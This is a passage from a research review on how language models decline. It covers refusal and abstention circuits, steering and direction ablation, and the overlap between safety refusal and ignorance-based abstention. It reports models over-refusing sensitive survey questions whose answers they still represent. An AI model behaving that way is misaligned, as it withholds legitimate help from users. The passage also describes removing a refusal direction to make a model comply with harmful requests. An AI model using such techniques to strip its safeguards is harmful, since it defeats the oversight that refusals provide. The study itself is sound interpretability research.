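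Recognising a name is also different from knowing a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked separately for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using only questions that a model had answered. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best feature reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.73. AUC is the chance that the feature correctly ranks a random wrong answer against a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, the feature is active on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation. It gives some warning of an error, but a developer who used it alone to decide when the model should decline would get many cases wrong.

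### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how an unfamiliar name leads to a reply that declines in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million features and mapped which features activate or suppress which others. They then checked the main connections by amplifying or suppressing the same features in the real model.

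One of their questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model apologised that it had no record of such a sports figure. Asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The researchers explain the difference as follows:

1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. The model is therefore inclined to decline before it has identified the subject.
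2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of those groups.
4. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, the features that promote a particular answer determine the reply.

The model normally has a 99.7 percent probability of opening its answer to the Batkin question with "I", the start of its apology. When Lindsey and colleagues amplified the "known answer" features to five times a normal level, that probability fell to 9 percent and the most likely reply became "Chess". When they amplified the "can't answer" features twentyfold on the Jordan question, the probability of opening with a refusal rose to 54 percent. One test counted against the account, because amplifying the "unknown name" features never made the model decline the Jordan question,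 even at strengths that broke the model.

This circuit may also explain some fabrications. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, it responded that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features, which then suppressed the "can't answer" group even though the model lacked the specific fact. When the researchers suppressed those "known" features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. By the same logic, over-abstention could occur when the "known" features fail to activate for something the model has learned, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report such a case.

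### A different path for harmful requests

Lindsey and colleagues also traced policy refusals in the same model. The model refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Features for the danger of mixing the two chemicals activated "harmful request" features, which activated features for "the assistant should refuse". Those features promoted "I" as the first word of its response.

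The "can't answer" features play no part in this account, but the researchers report no test of whether a harmful request activates them, or whether a question about an unknown name activates the "harmful request" features. The two paths demonstrably overlap at the start, where features for a conversation between a user and an assistant contribute to both, and at the end, where both usually lead to a reply that opens with "I".

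The published diagrams don't establish that the paths are separate in between, because they keep only the most important connections and could omit a weaker link. The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and many of the tests needed far stronger changes than would occur naturally. Studies that directly compare epistemic abstention with policy refusal, such as Son and colleagues', are better evidence on whether the paths are separate.

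The bleach example supports the finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "harmful request" features, the model stopped refusing but wrote a public safety warning instead of the advertisement, so it still had the information about the danger.

### Questions that have no answer

A question can have no answer even when everything in it is familiar. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, and the Python expression (1).startswith("1") produces an error because numbers don't support checking whether they begin with a certain character. Models nevertheless gave answers such as 0 for the first and "True" for the second. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) asked whether a model fails on such questions because it has no signal that they are impossible, or because the signal doesn't lead it to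 decline.

They wrote 800 maths items and 800 code items, using matched answerable and impossible versions, and tested 11 models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. They looked for an impossibility direction in four steps:

1. Run the model on answerable prompts and find the 100 directions along which the activations vary most. These mostly reflect topic, format and sentence structure.
2. Remove those directions from the activations for all prompts.
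3. Subtract the average of what remains for answerable prompts from the average for impossible ones, and rescale the result to length 1.
4. Score new prompts by the cosine between their remaining activation and this direction.

Across the 22 combinations of model and subject, the mean AUC was 0.939 and the lowest was 0.841. Given one impossible and one answerable prompt, the score therefore identified the impossible one about 94 percent of the time on average, before the model had written anything. Difficulty doesn't explain this result. In a test of this, the AUC was 0.61 for distinguishing hard questions from easy ones and 0.96 for identifying impossible ones.

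Du and Hu then built a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues had done. Its mean cosine with the impossibility direction was 0.087, and no combination exceeded 0.130. This overlap is above chance but very low. The result depends partly on step 2. Without that step, the mean cosine was 0.240 and the highest was 0.781. Du and Hu attribute about four fifths of this larger overlap to the general features of prompts that step 2 removes. That interpretation is reasonable, but another researcher could count some of the removed overlap as a real similarity between the two directions.

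The low figure might also simply reflect the different subject matter of harmful requests and impossible maths questions. To address this, Du and Hu compared impossible prompts with one another. They took the difference between the averages for prompts where the model pointed out the problem and prompts where it answered anyway. The resulting direction had a mean cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the refusal direction. So a model's tendency to point out an impossible question is partly related to its signal for impossibility, and hardly related to the direction for refusing harmful requests.

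### A signal that often goes unused

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Du and Hu also steered four models. They added the impossibility direction on answerable prompts, to see whether the model would object, and subtracted it on impossible prompts where the model already objected. They measured how often the reply changed in the expected way, then subtracted the rate for a random direction of the same strength. Suppose 50 answerable prompts normally get ordinary answers. If the impossibility direction makes the model object to 20 of them and the random direction to 1, the effect is 40 − 2 = 38 percentage points.

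The four models, three subjects (maths, code and questions about a short passage) and two directions of change gave 24 combinations. The best effect was between 33 and 52 points in 10 of them, all in maths or code. Another 10 showed smaller positive effects, and the remaining 4 had too few usable prompts to measure. Only Mistral-7B passed 30 points in both directions for both maths and code. In several other cases, stronger steering made the output degenerate before it changed the behaviour.

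The steering rarely produced an explicit refusal. When Du and Hu counted only phrases such as "I cannot" or "I do not know", the effect was 5 points or less in 47 of 48 measurable conditions. Instead, the models became more likely to point out that the question was invalid. A test that counts only standard refusal phrases would have missed nearly all of this change.

Du and Hu conclude that models answer impossible questions mainly because of a routing failure. The model has a usable signal that no valid answer exists, but its trained mechanism for refusing harmful requests doesn't respond to that signal. The evidence for the signal is strong, but the claim about routing is weaker because the study compares only two directions linked to declining, and a model might have others. The cosine of 0.40 also means the signal already has some connection to behaviour, so "underused" may be more accurate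 than "unused".

The labels are another weakness, because language models helped classify the steered replies and Du reviewed the uncertain cases but not every reply. A second check, also done with help from language models, found that the original labels were too generous for 10 of 37 apparent changes in Mistral's code replies, but this didn't alter the main effect for that case.

The study's scope is a bigger limitation. Epistemic abstention usually concerns facts that a better-informed model would know, but the closest test used passages that didn't contain the requested information. Adding the direction in that test had effects of only 4 to 24 points. Du and Hu couldn't reliably measure the effect of removing it, because the models already almost never declined those questions.

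An informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B found a similar gap on a wider range of questions. Just under a third of the 3,369 questions were unanswerable, for reasons such as being speculative, subjective or contradictory. A probe at one of the middle layers separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4 percent accuracy, averaged over the two groups. But the model declined only 24 percent of the unanswerable questions, and it declined 27 percent of the answerable ones.

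Some of that comparison may be reasonable, even though it looks absurd at first, because many of the answerable questions came from trivia collections and the model may not have known the answers. The probe measured only whether a question has an answer, and it may not have measured that cleanly. The two groups came from different sources, so the probe could have relied on differences in style. Du and Hu's matched prompts reduce this problem.

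The results also differ on whether models decline more often when the signal is stronger. In Du and Hu's models, impossible prompts that the model objected to lay further along the impossibility direction, on average, than those it answered. In the Llama experiment, the signal was slightly stronger on the unanswerable questions that the model answered than on those it declined. A small language model labelled the Llama replies, and only 15 were checked by a human. The experiment is evidence of a gap between signal and behaviour in a second setting, but it involved no steering and can't explain the cause.

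### What exists before post-training

Several of these signals seem to come from pretraining, before developers teach the model to decline. Ferrando and colleagues found their features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 models that had only been pretrained, and the same features affected whether the chat versions declined. Du and Hu found the impossibility signal in all six pretrained models they checked, with a mean AUC of about 0.98 on maths.

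The same may be true of harm. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular harms, such as blackmail, that are active mostly in ordinary documents. These feed into more general "harmful request" features, which are active mostly in conversations with an assistant. When they trained their substitute features only on pretraining text, very few refusal features appeared. They suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects this knowledge to refusal.

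OLMo-3 allows a more direct check, because its developers published versions from different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson used the same contrast of requests to compute a refusal direction in the pretrained model and in the finished chat model. The two directions had a cosine of 0.155, about twice the level expected by chance, so pretraining leaves at most a weak precursor of the refusal direction. The direction for moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning shifted it once, to a cosine of about 0.76 with its earlier position, and it stayed there through later training.

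If post-training mainly connects existing signals to replies, that would help explain why Lu and colleagues needed only 1,000 refusals to make small models decline most harmful requests. It would also suggest that connecting one signal to a reply doesn't automatically connect another. Du and Hu compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model with its pretrained base model and found that the cosine between impossibility and refusal had changed by only about 0.0001. They suggest that developers may have to train models directly on impossible questions.

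## Whether the two kinds of declining share a mechanism

A model's signals for harmful requests and for unanswerable questions might feed a single mechanism for declining, or each might have its own. This matters to developers because, if the mechanism is shared, training that changes policy refusal will probably change epistemic abstention too. Four studies from 2026 address the question, and at first sight their findings contradict one another.

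All four start from the subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction, here called the safety direction to distinguish it from the others. The knowledge direction comes from the same calculation, using questions that the model should decline for lack of knowledge and questions that it can answer. If one mechanism handles both kinds of declining, the two directions should point roughly the same way, and interfering with one should disturb both behaviours.

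### How closely the directions agree

Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found hardly any similarity between the safety and knowledge directions. Their cosine averaged 0.049 across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and never exceeded 0.183. Smaller checks at the top safety layer gave −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma-2-9B.

Son and colleagues found strong agreement, using prompts that they matched much more tightly. Each of their 213 sets contains four requests on one topic in nearly the same words. One calls for epistemic abstention, one calls for policy refusal, and each has an answerable partner. In an example that they gave to the model writing the prompts, all four requests ask how to find a phone number:

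| | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| **Safety** | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | The building's management office |

GPT-4o-mini wrote 600 candidate pairs, and a series of filters removed most of them. The last filter kept a set only if all six test models declined both requests they should decline and answered both partner requests. Three of the models were ordinary open chat models, and the other three were versions that Son and colleagues had fine-tuned on both kinds of declining. The cosine between the two directions peaked between a quarter and half of the way through the layers, at 0.70 to 0.79 depending on the model. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72. On a separate set of 125 matched examples based on XSTest, it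 was 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B.

Itai and colleagues paired prompts within each kind of declining, but did not match the knowledge prompts to the safety prompts. They replaced a real name with an invented one in ordinary search queries for the knowledge pairs, and a harmful action with a harmless one in harmful instructions for the safety pairs. They computed each direction from 64 such pairs in Qwen3-4B. The directions that steered the model most effectively, at layer 19 for knowledge and layer 17 for safety, had a cosine similarity of 0.19. A third direction, for ambiguous questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the knowledge direction and 0.09 with the safety direction.

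Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of request. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and one consists of harmless requests that only sound alarming. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, indeterminate, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human. None of these isolates a lack of knowledge, so the study tests a related question and not declining from ignorance itself. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between the directions for these four categories and those for the six safety categories ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. Sampling noise can't explain that spread, because directions from fresh samples of the same category had cosine similarities of about 0.96 or higher.

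| Study | Model | Where the researchers measured | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | Average over all layers | 0.05 |
| Aaliyan | Gemma-2-9B | Top layer for safety | 0.12 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Most effective layer for each direction | 0.19 |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| Son and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Layer of closest agreement | 0.71 |

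### Why the cosines differ

The studies do not share a set of prompts, so any explanation of the gap is an inference. The choice of model seems to matter little, since three of the studies used Gemma-2-9B and their results for it cover nearly the whole range.

The choice of layer explains some of the gap. Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions agree most, while Aaliyan's main figure is an average. But even the best layer in Aaliyan's Llama model reached only 0.183, so a different choice of layer would still leave most of the gap. Itai and colleagues compare directions from two layers, which may lower their figure slightly, because the same property can have a somewhat different direction in each layer.

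The prompts are a more likely cause. Son and colleagues drew theirs from 20 mostly sensitive topics, including access to personal data, forged documents, malware and self-harm. The knowledge requests come from the same topics, so a typical one asks about an invented target in a setting where a real one would raise concerns. A model might decline such a request partly on safety grounds, whereas a question about who wrote an invented novel gives it no reason to suspect harm. The last filter checked only that the models declined, and a human review of 75 sets checked the wording of the requests, so neither tested why the models declined.

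The choice of answerable partners may also have raised the cosine. In the phone number example, both subtractions compare a named person with an institution. Any difference in how a model represents requests about people and requests about institutions would therefore appear in both directions, even if it had nothing to do with declining. Son and colleagues checked whether shared sentence templates explained the similarity, and found that activations for the two declined requests were less alike than those for the two answerable partners at every layer of every model. That is good evidence against templates, but it doesn't address a difference that both pairs share, such as the one between a person and an institution.

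Joad and colleagues' results show that the choice of prompts can greatly change how similar the safety and non-safety directions are, even with the same model and layer. They built one safety direction from CoCoNot, the collection that also supplied the four non-safety categories, and another from WildGuardMix, a different collection. The CoCoNot safety direction had an average cosine of 0.64 with the four non-safety directions, compared with 0.24 for the WildGuardMix one. The shared source may account for part of that gap, though the two sets of safety prompts may also differ in content.

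The way the directions are computed may have raised both averages, though it can't explain the gap between them. Each direction is a category's average activation minus the average for harmless prompts, which all come from one shared pool taken from WildGuardMix. Subtracting a common average makes even unrelated directions look similar. Suppose the average activations for two unrelated categories and for the harmless prompts are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two differences are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. Joad and colleagues describe typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as a sign of distinct directions, and this calculation suggests that some of the remaining similarity may come from the method.

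Differences in content can also make the cosine low when the decision to decline is fully shared. Suppose the knowledge direction is (1, 2, 0) and the safety direction is (1, 0, 2). The first number represents the decision to decline, which is identical in both cases. The second represents what is specific to invented names, and the third what is specific to harmful actions. The cosine is 1 / (√5 × √5) = 0.2, close to the figure that Itai and colleagues report. So neither their figure nor the low cosine that Du and Hu found for impossible questions rules out a fully shared decision.

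The directions evidently carry some information about the reason for declining, mixed with information about the prompts. Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts used to derive a direction, changing the reason for declining while keeping the topic the same. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of replies that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites of this kind, three shifted the stated reason slightly in the intended direction and two had no effect.

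### What projections and probes add

Son and colleagues also report that a common component accounts for most of each direction. They rescaled the knowledge and safety directions to length 1, took the line halfway between them, and measured how far each direction extends along that line. The result, called the common projection, was 0.92 to 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. This number follows from the cosine between the two directions alone, so it isn't additional evidence of sharing.

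Let k and s be the two rescaled directions and c their cosine. The sum k + s points along the halfway line and has length √(2 + 2c). The projection p of either direction onto that line is therefore

p = (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2),

which rearranges to

c = 2p² − 1.

A cosine of 0.70 gives a common projection of 0.92, and a cosine of 0.79 gives 0.95, which matches the reported range. Even two unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0, would have a common projection of 0.71. Aaliyan's cosine of about 0.05 would give 0.72. A reader who saw only the 0.72 might conclude that the two kinds of declining mostly share a mechanism, when their directions are almost at right angles.

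Probes provide more independent evidence. Son and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish safety requests that a model should decline from the answerable requests paired with them, then applied it unchanged to the knowledge requests. It classified 80 to 86 percent of them correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe trained on knowledge requests scored only 58 to 63 percent on safety requests. The gap appeared in all six models, the two newer ones and the XSTest-based examples.

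Son and colleagues take this to mean that policy refusal relies more on the shared component, while epistemic abstention depends more on a later check of whether the question has a supportable answer. But unequal transfer could also arise if the two kinds of request lie at different distances along the same line. Suppose answerable requests score 0 on that line, safety requests 4 and knowledge requests 10. A probe trained on safety requests would set its cut-off near 2 and also catch the knowledge requests. A probe trained on knowledge requests would set its cut-off near 5 and miss the safety requests, even though the property is the same.

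The probes' scores on their own kind of request fit this explanation. Knowledge probes scored 95 to 96 percent on knowledge requests, while safety probes scored 82 to 86 percent on safety requests, so the knowledge requests seem to be further from their partners. A measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off, such as AUC, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published transfer results give only accuracy.

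A probe trained to distinguish both kinds of declined request from all the answerable ones beat a version trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUC. A probe trained to distinguish knowledge requests from safety requests beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. So in these prompts, the models' activations indicate whether a request should be declined much more clearly than why. This supports a shared component, but the same result would be expected if the models represented many of the knowledge requests as suspicious.

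### What happens to one kind when researchers interfere with the other

Tests of behaviour carry more weight than geometry, which can't settle whether the two kinds of declining share a mechanism. Aaliyan removed the safety direction from Llama-3.1-8B and measured both kinds. In the setting where removal worked best, the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 0.98 to 0.16. Epistemic abstention moved from 0.82 to 0.88, a change small enough to be chance. If abstention had depended on the safety direction, it should have fallen sharply, so this is the clearest evidence that reducing one kind of declining can leave the other intact.

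The reverse experiment, which would test whether policy refusal survives removing the knowledge direction, is much less informative here because removing that direction only weakly affected abstention itself. A probe separated the two groups of knowledge prompts perfectly at the chosen layer, so the model clearly represents some difference between them. But abstention may depend on several directions, or on something that merely accompanies the one Aaliyan found. Either way, the cosine of 0.049 is between a direction that controls policy refusal and one that doesn't control abstention by itself.

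Joad and colleagues found more overlap when they ran a similar test on requests that Gemma-2-9B had originally refused. After they removed a safety direction, the model still refused 0 to 15 percent of prompts in the safety, policy and over-refusal categories and 34 to 45 percent in the four non-safety categories, so the removal also eliminated more than half of the non-safety refusals. Residual rates in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B were mostly in a similar range, from 11 to 49 percent, but the prompts were selected because Gemma had refused them, so these rates don't show how much refusal fell in those models.

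In Gemma, the non-safety refusals were hard to remove. On a second set of test prompts, removing a direction built from 32 WildGuardMix safety prompts ended 96 percent of the policy refusals but only 25 percent of the non-safety ones. The researchers then built a direction from short, clearly refused prompts in all 11 categories, which should have captured whatever the categories share. On average, removing this direction also ended 96 percent of the policy refusals, but only 35 percent of the non-safety ones. A good part of non-safety declining in this model therefore seems to depend on something other than what the categories share.

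Subtracting the safety direction gave a different impression. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who played Susie Trenton, a character who doesn't exist, in the film *When We First Met*. Normally the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall such a character, and gave no answer. When the researchers subtracted the safety direction, it replied that the part was played by Emily Lacey, an actress who doesn't exist either. The intervention was aimed at policy refusal, but here it made the model fabricate an answer instead of declining from ignorance.

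That is a single example, but the wider results agree with it. Steering along either the safety or the knowledge direction changed how often the model declined both questions of the other kind and ambiguous questions. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model decline fewer questions about invented things but barely affected how often it declined on policy grounds. Random directions of the same length had no consistent effect, so these changes weren't simply the result of disturbing the model.

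Aaliyan's result need not contradict this one, because removing a direction is much gentler than subtracting a large multiple of it. If two directions have cosine c, removing one leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the other's length. That is 99.9 percent for a cosine of 0.05 and 98 percent for 0.19, so abstention should persist in both cases, as it did in Llama. With a cosine of 0.75, like those that Son and colleagues report, only 66 percent would be left, and abstention would probably be impaired.

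Subtraction, on the other hand, keeps moving the activation after cancelling its existing component along the direction. Itai and colleagues subtracted 16 units of the safety direction. With a cosine of 0.19, this also moves the activation about 16 × 0.19 = 3 units backwards along the knowledge direction, though the estimate is rough because the cosine compares two layers. When they steered along a direction directly, pushes much smaller than 16 units had noticeable effects, so 3 units could plausibly matter. A strong intervention can therefore cause side effects through a small overlap, even if abstention doesn't normally depend on the safety direction.

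The same applies to adding a direction. Joad and colleagues steered three models along each of the 11 directions in turn, on 200 prompts chosen so that the unsteered models refused exactly half. In Gemma, every direction raised refusal to 92–100 percent on harmful prompts and 93–100 percent on harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act like one control knob for whether the model declines, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how it words the reply.

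That conclusion rests on very strong steering. At about a third of that strength, the four non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 38 to 40 percent of harmless prompts, while the safety, policy and over-refusal directions made it refuse 56 to 82 percent. Steering also didn't always increase refusals. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate at about half, where it had started. Finally, the automatic classifier tends to count requests for clarification as refusals, which makes a reply asking for more context look the same as one citing the law.

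### Commit, then specify

Son and colleagues propose that a model declines in two steps, which they call "commit-then-specify". A shared component first commits the model to declining, and later layers specify whether the reason is missing knowledge or a rule. This would explain why refusals on different grounds sound so similar, and it fits what Joad and colleagues found about wording. When they steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it still refused harmful requests, but every refusal cited its nature or abilities instead of safety. When they used the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma said in 76 percent of cases that the request was unclear. In the other two models, the stated reasons matched the steering direction less closely. In Llama-3-8B, steering along the "human" direction still produced safety reasons more often than any other kind.

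Much of the evidence for the order of the two steps comes from the layers where they appear. The knowledge and safety directions are most closely aligned in the first half of the network. To find where they diverge, Son and colleagues took the component of the final-layer knowledge direction that lies outside the common line and measured how far the difference between declined and answerable requests extends along it at each layer. The values for both kinds of request stay near zero through most of the network, then move sharply in opposite directions in the last layers.

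The measurement itself produces some of that pattern. Because the common line lies exactly halfway between the two directions, the parts left over are mirror images, so the two kinds must fall on opposite sides at the final layer. Activations also tend to grow with depth, and the researchers didn't rescale the differences at each layer, so differences in late layers tend to look larger. When they repeated the analysis with other layers as the reference, the separation was still concentrated late. This makes it less likely that the choice of the final layer produced the result, but it doesn't remove the effect of growing activations.

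A model must also have information about its reason for declining well before the last layers. The unequal probe transfer appears from the early layers on, and Ferrando and colleagues found features for unfamiliar names in the middle layers. So "specify" can only describe when the reason begins to shape the reply.

The shared component may instead reflect only the apologetic wording that tends to open both kinds of reply. If so, the two kinds of declining could have entirely separate causes and overlap only where the model generates its opening words.

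Son and colleagues' vocabulary readout fits this rival explanation well. The method, called the logit lens, passes activations through the part of the model that converts its final activations into next-word scores, to show which words a direction favours. In their fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the common direction at the final layer raises the scores of "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The difference between the knowledge and safety directions separates words such as "based" and "presently" from words such as "legal", "illegal" and "privacy". Commit-then-specify predicts both results, but a shared habit of apologising predicts the first equally well. The readout would find shared wording at the final layer under either account, because that layer's output determines the next word.

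The steering tests can't settle which account is right either. Adding the knowledge or safety direction made the models decline more answerable requests, with a strong effect in the Llama version, a moderate one in Qwen and a small one in Gemma. But the tests counted refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", so a direction that only added an apology would also have raised the count. The location of the relevant attention heads also gives the rival account some support. In the Llama and Qwen versions, the heads that contribute most to the common direction are concentrated in the last fifth of the network, though in Gemma they are spread through earlier layers.

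The best evidence against the rival explanation is that the two directions agree most closely between a quarter and half of the way through the network, which is probably too early for a choice of opening words. But early agreement doesn't establish a commitment to decline, because it could equally reflect the sensitive topics that both kinds of request share, or the fact that their answerable counterparts concern an institution instead of a person. Itai and colleagues' prompts avoid both problems, and the directions derived from them still overlap more than chance would predict, and each still affects the behaviour associated with the other. The two kinds of declining therefore likely share some component before the final wording, but a much smaller one than a cosine of 0.75 suggests.

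### How much depends on the opening words

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) looked more closely at what a direction for epistemic abstention controls. Its main test model, Qwen3-1.7B, was asked 784 factual questions and declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly every refusal began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei scored each entry in the model's vocabulary against the direction that separated refusals from wrong answers, and the ten highest-scoring entries were all forms of the word "as".

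Kazei then pushed the model along this direction once, just before it began to reply, on 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. With a push almost as large as the activation itself, 97 percent of the replies opened with refusal wording, but only 30 percent were refusals. The rest started as if to decline and then answered. Writing the opening words into the reply without changing the activations produced about the same share of refusals, roughly one in three. So in this model, the direction seems to do little beyond setting the first word.

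A direction can therefore look like a mechanism for declining while mostly controlling how a reply begins. A steering test that counted only openings would have shown near-total success. The rate of genuine refusals varies between models. In Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push turned 87 percent of wrong answers into refusals, but pushes no larger than the activation turned only 30 to 40 percent, compared with 3 to 20 percent for random directions.

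But opening words matter. When Kazei pushed strongly the other way on 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had declined, none of the replies opened with refusal wording, and 77 percent became wrong answers. Suppressing the opening therefore led to fabrications, while the same push left at least 93 percent of the model's correct answers correct. If the first word can decide whether a model declines, a component that selects "sorry" partly commits the model to declining as well as affecting its style, and the two accounts of the shared component are closer than they first appear.

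The study also gives a reason to distrust vocabulary readouts. A sparse autoencoder feature associated with words like "Sorry" and "Oops" was active on 97 percent of Qwen's refusals, but those words never appeared in the replies, and pushing the model along the feature's direction didn't produce them. An apologetic element can evidently be present in the activations during an epistemic abstention without affecting what the model writes. The "sorry" in Son and colleagues' readout could be a similar by-product, since neither the readout nor their steering tests show that it contributes to the decision.

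The low cosines between the safety and knowledge directions, 0.05 and 0.19, also don't prove that the two kinds of declining work separately. Kazei used different methods to find several directions intended to capture the same behaviour in the same model. Two of them had a cosine of just 0.16, yet either could make nearly every reply open with refusal wording. Aaliyan's removal experiment is better evidence because it measured what the model did.

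Kazei didn't test whether the knowledge direction overlaps with the safety direction, and most of the steering results come from groups of 30 questions. The mechanism may also vary from one model to another. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default unless it recognises the subject, while Qwen3-1.7B seems to attempt an answer by default and decline when something marks the question as too recent. Qwen3-1.7B declined about a third of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, compared with 97.5 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei suggests that post-training sets the default, because Llama 3's developers describe training it to decline questions that it confidently gets wrong, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If so, how much of a mechanism the two kinds of declining share may depend on how the developer trained each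 one.

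## Side effects of refusal training on knowledge and calibration

If the two kinds of declining share a component, training a model in one should change the other. But such a change isn't enough to show interference, because fine-tuning on almost anything alters a model's behavior. A fair test would fine-tune one copy of a model on safety refusals and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then compare how often each declines for lack of knowledge. None of the studies below makes that full comparison, so each leaves some doubt about whether its side effects come from the specific kind of training or from fine-tuning in general.

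### Answers that policy refusals hide

When a safety-trained model declines a question, it may have lost the answer or may still have it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) investigated which is the case in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The prompts either asked the question directly, told the model to imagine being a citizen of a given country, or asked how an average citizen would respond. They then compared the models' answers with the average human answer in each country.

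Twenty-nine of the questions were about topics that safety training commonly targets, such as domestic violence and acceptance of gay people. Another 47 were about harmless topics, such as the importance of family. Across all 26 models, the refusal rate averaged 7.3 percentage points higher on the sensitive questions than on the harmless ones. Despite the paper's title, this gap measures extra refusals, not lost knowledge. The average includes models from early stages of training, and among the 17 fully trained models the gap was 11.5 points (23.9 percent against 12.4 percent). Model size didn't predict the gap.

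The refusal labels behind these figures were unreliable. A small language model had assigned them, and when three people checked 500 of its decisions, they found that 27 percent of the supposed refusals contained an answer. In one, the model wrote that it had no specific data but would estimate 3. A set of rules that had agreed closely with the three people then flagged 36.5 percent of all 218,901 replies labeled as refusals as probably not refusals.

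Relabelling those replies as answers reduced the average gap only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, presumably because the mistakes affected harmless and sensitive questions alike. The gaps for individual models changed much more. For FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic model, the gap fell from 20.5 points to 1.9. The average is therefore fairly reliable, but the figure for any single model may not be.

To find out whether the models still had the answers, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the moment of refusal. They read off the probability of each valid answer at the start of the reply, calculated the average answer those probabilities implied, and scored it against the survey:

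score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ length of the scale.

On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 3 when the survey average is 2 scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. On the sensitive questions, the withheld answers scored 0.718 on average, and the answers the models gave freely scored 0.690. The researchers conclude that safety training mostly blocks knowledge without erasing it.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the questions that models refused were different from the ones they answered. Models may refuse more often on topics where public opinion is lopsided and easy to predict. The difference in average score also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions.

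Successive versions of one model are better evidence. OLMo-3-32B refused 9 percent of the sensitive questions after fine-tuning on examples, 19 percent after training on preferences, and 36 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. In the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose even on questions that the model had answered at every stage, so refusals of harder questions don't fully explain the rise.

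It is less clear that safety training caused the refusals. Refusals nearly doubled in the final stage, which rewards answers that an automatic check can verify and isn't obviously safety training. The pretrained version of OLMo-3-32B, before any of these stages, already had a measured refusal rate of 20 percent.

The study gives good evidence that models decline questions whose answers they still represent. It doesn't show that safety training affects declining from ignorance, because the researchers didn't separate refusals that cited missing data from other refusals.

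### Confidence after preference training

GPT-4's calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, but that stage included far more than safety examples, so the change can't be attributed to refusals.

One proposed cause of overconfidence applies to preference training in general. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that this encourages overconfidence. The DPO objective depends on the ratio between the two replies' probabilities, so it stays the same if both probabilities halve. It doesn't tie a reply's probability to how often such replies are correct, and it keeps rewarding the model for making that ratio larger.

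This argument is based on the formula, and the damage seems to depend on how developers use the method. *TUR-DPO* (2026) tests a variant of DPO that accounts for how uncertain each preference pair is. The variant had a lower calibration error and a lower Brier score than ordinary DPO. Adding harmless distracting material to the prompts raised ordinary DPO's calibration error by 0.02, while the variant's stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. Neither paper separates safety preferences from other preferences, so both are evidence about preference training as a whole, not about interference between the two kinds of declining.

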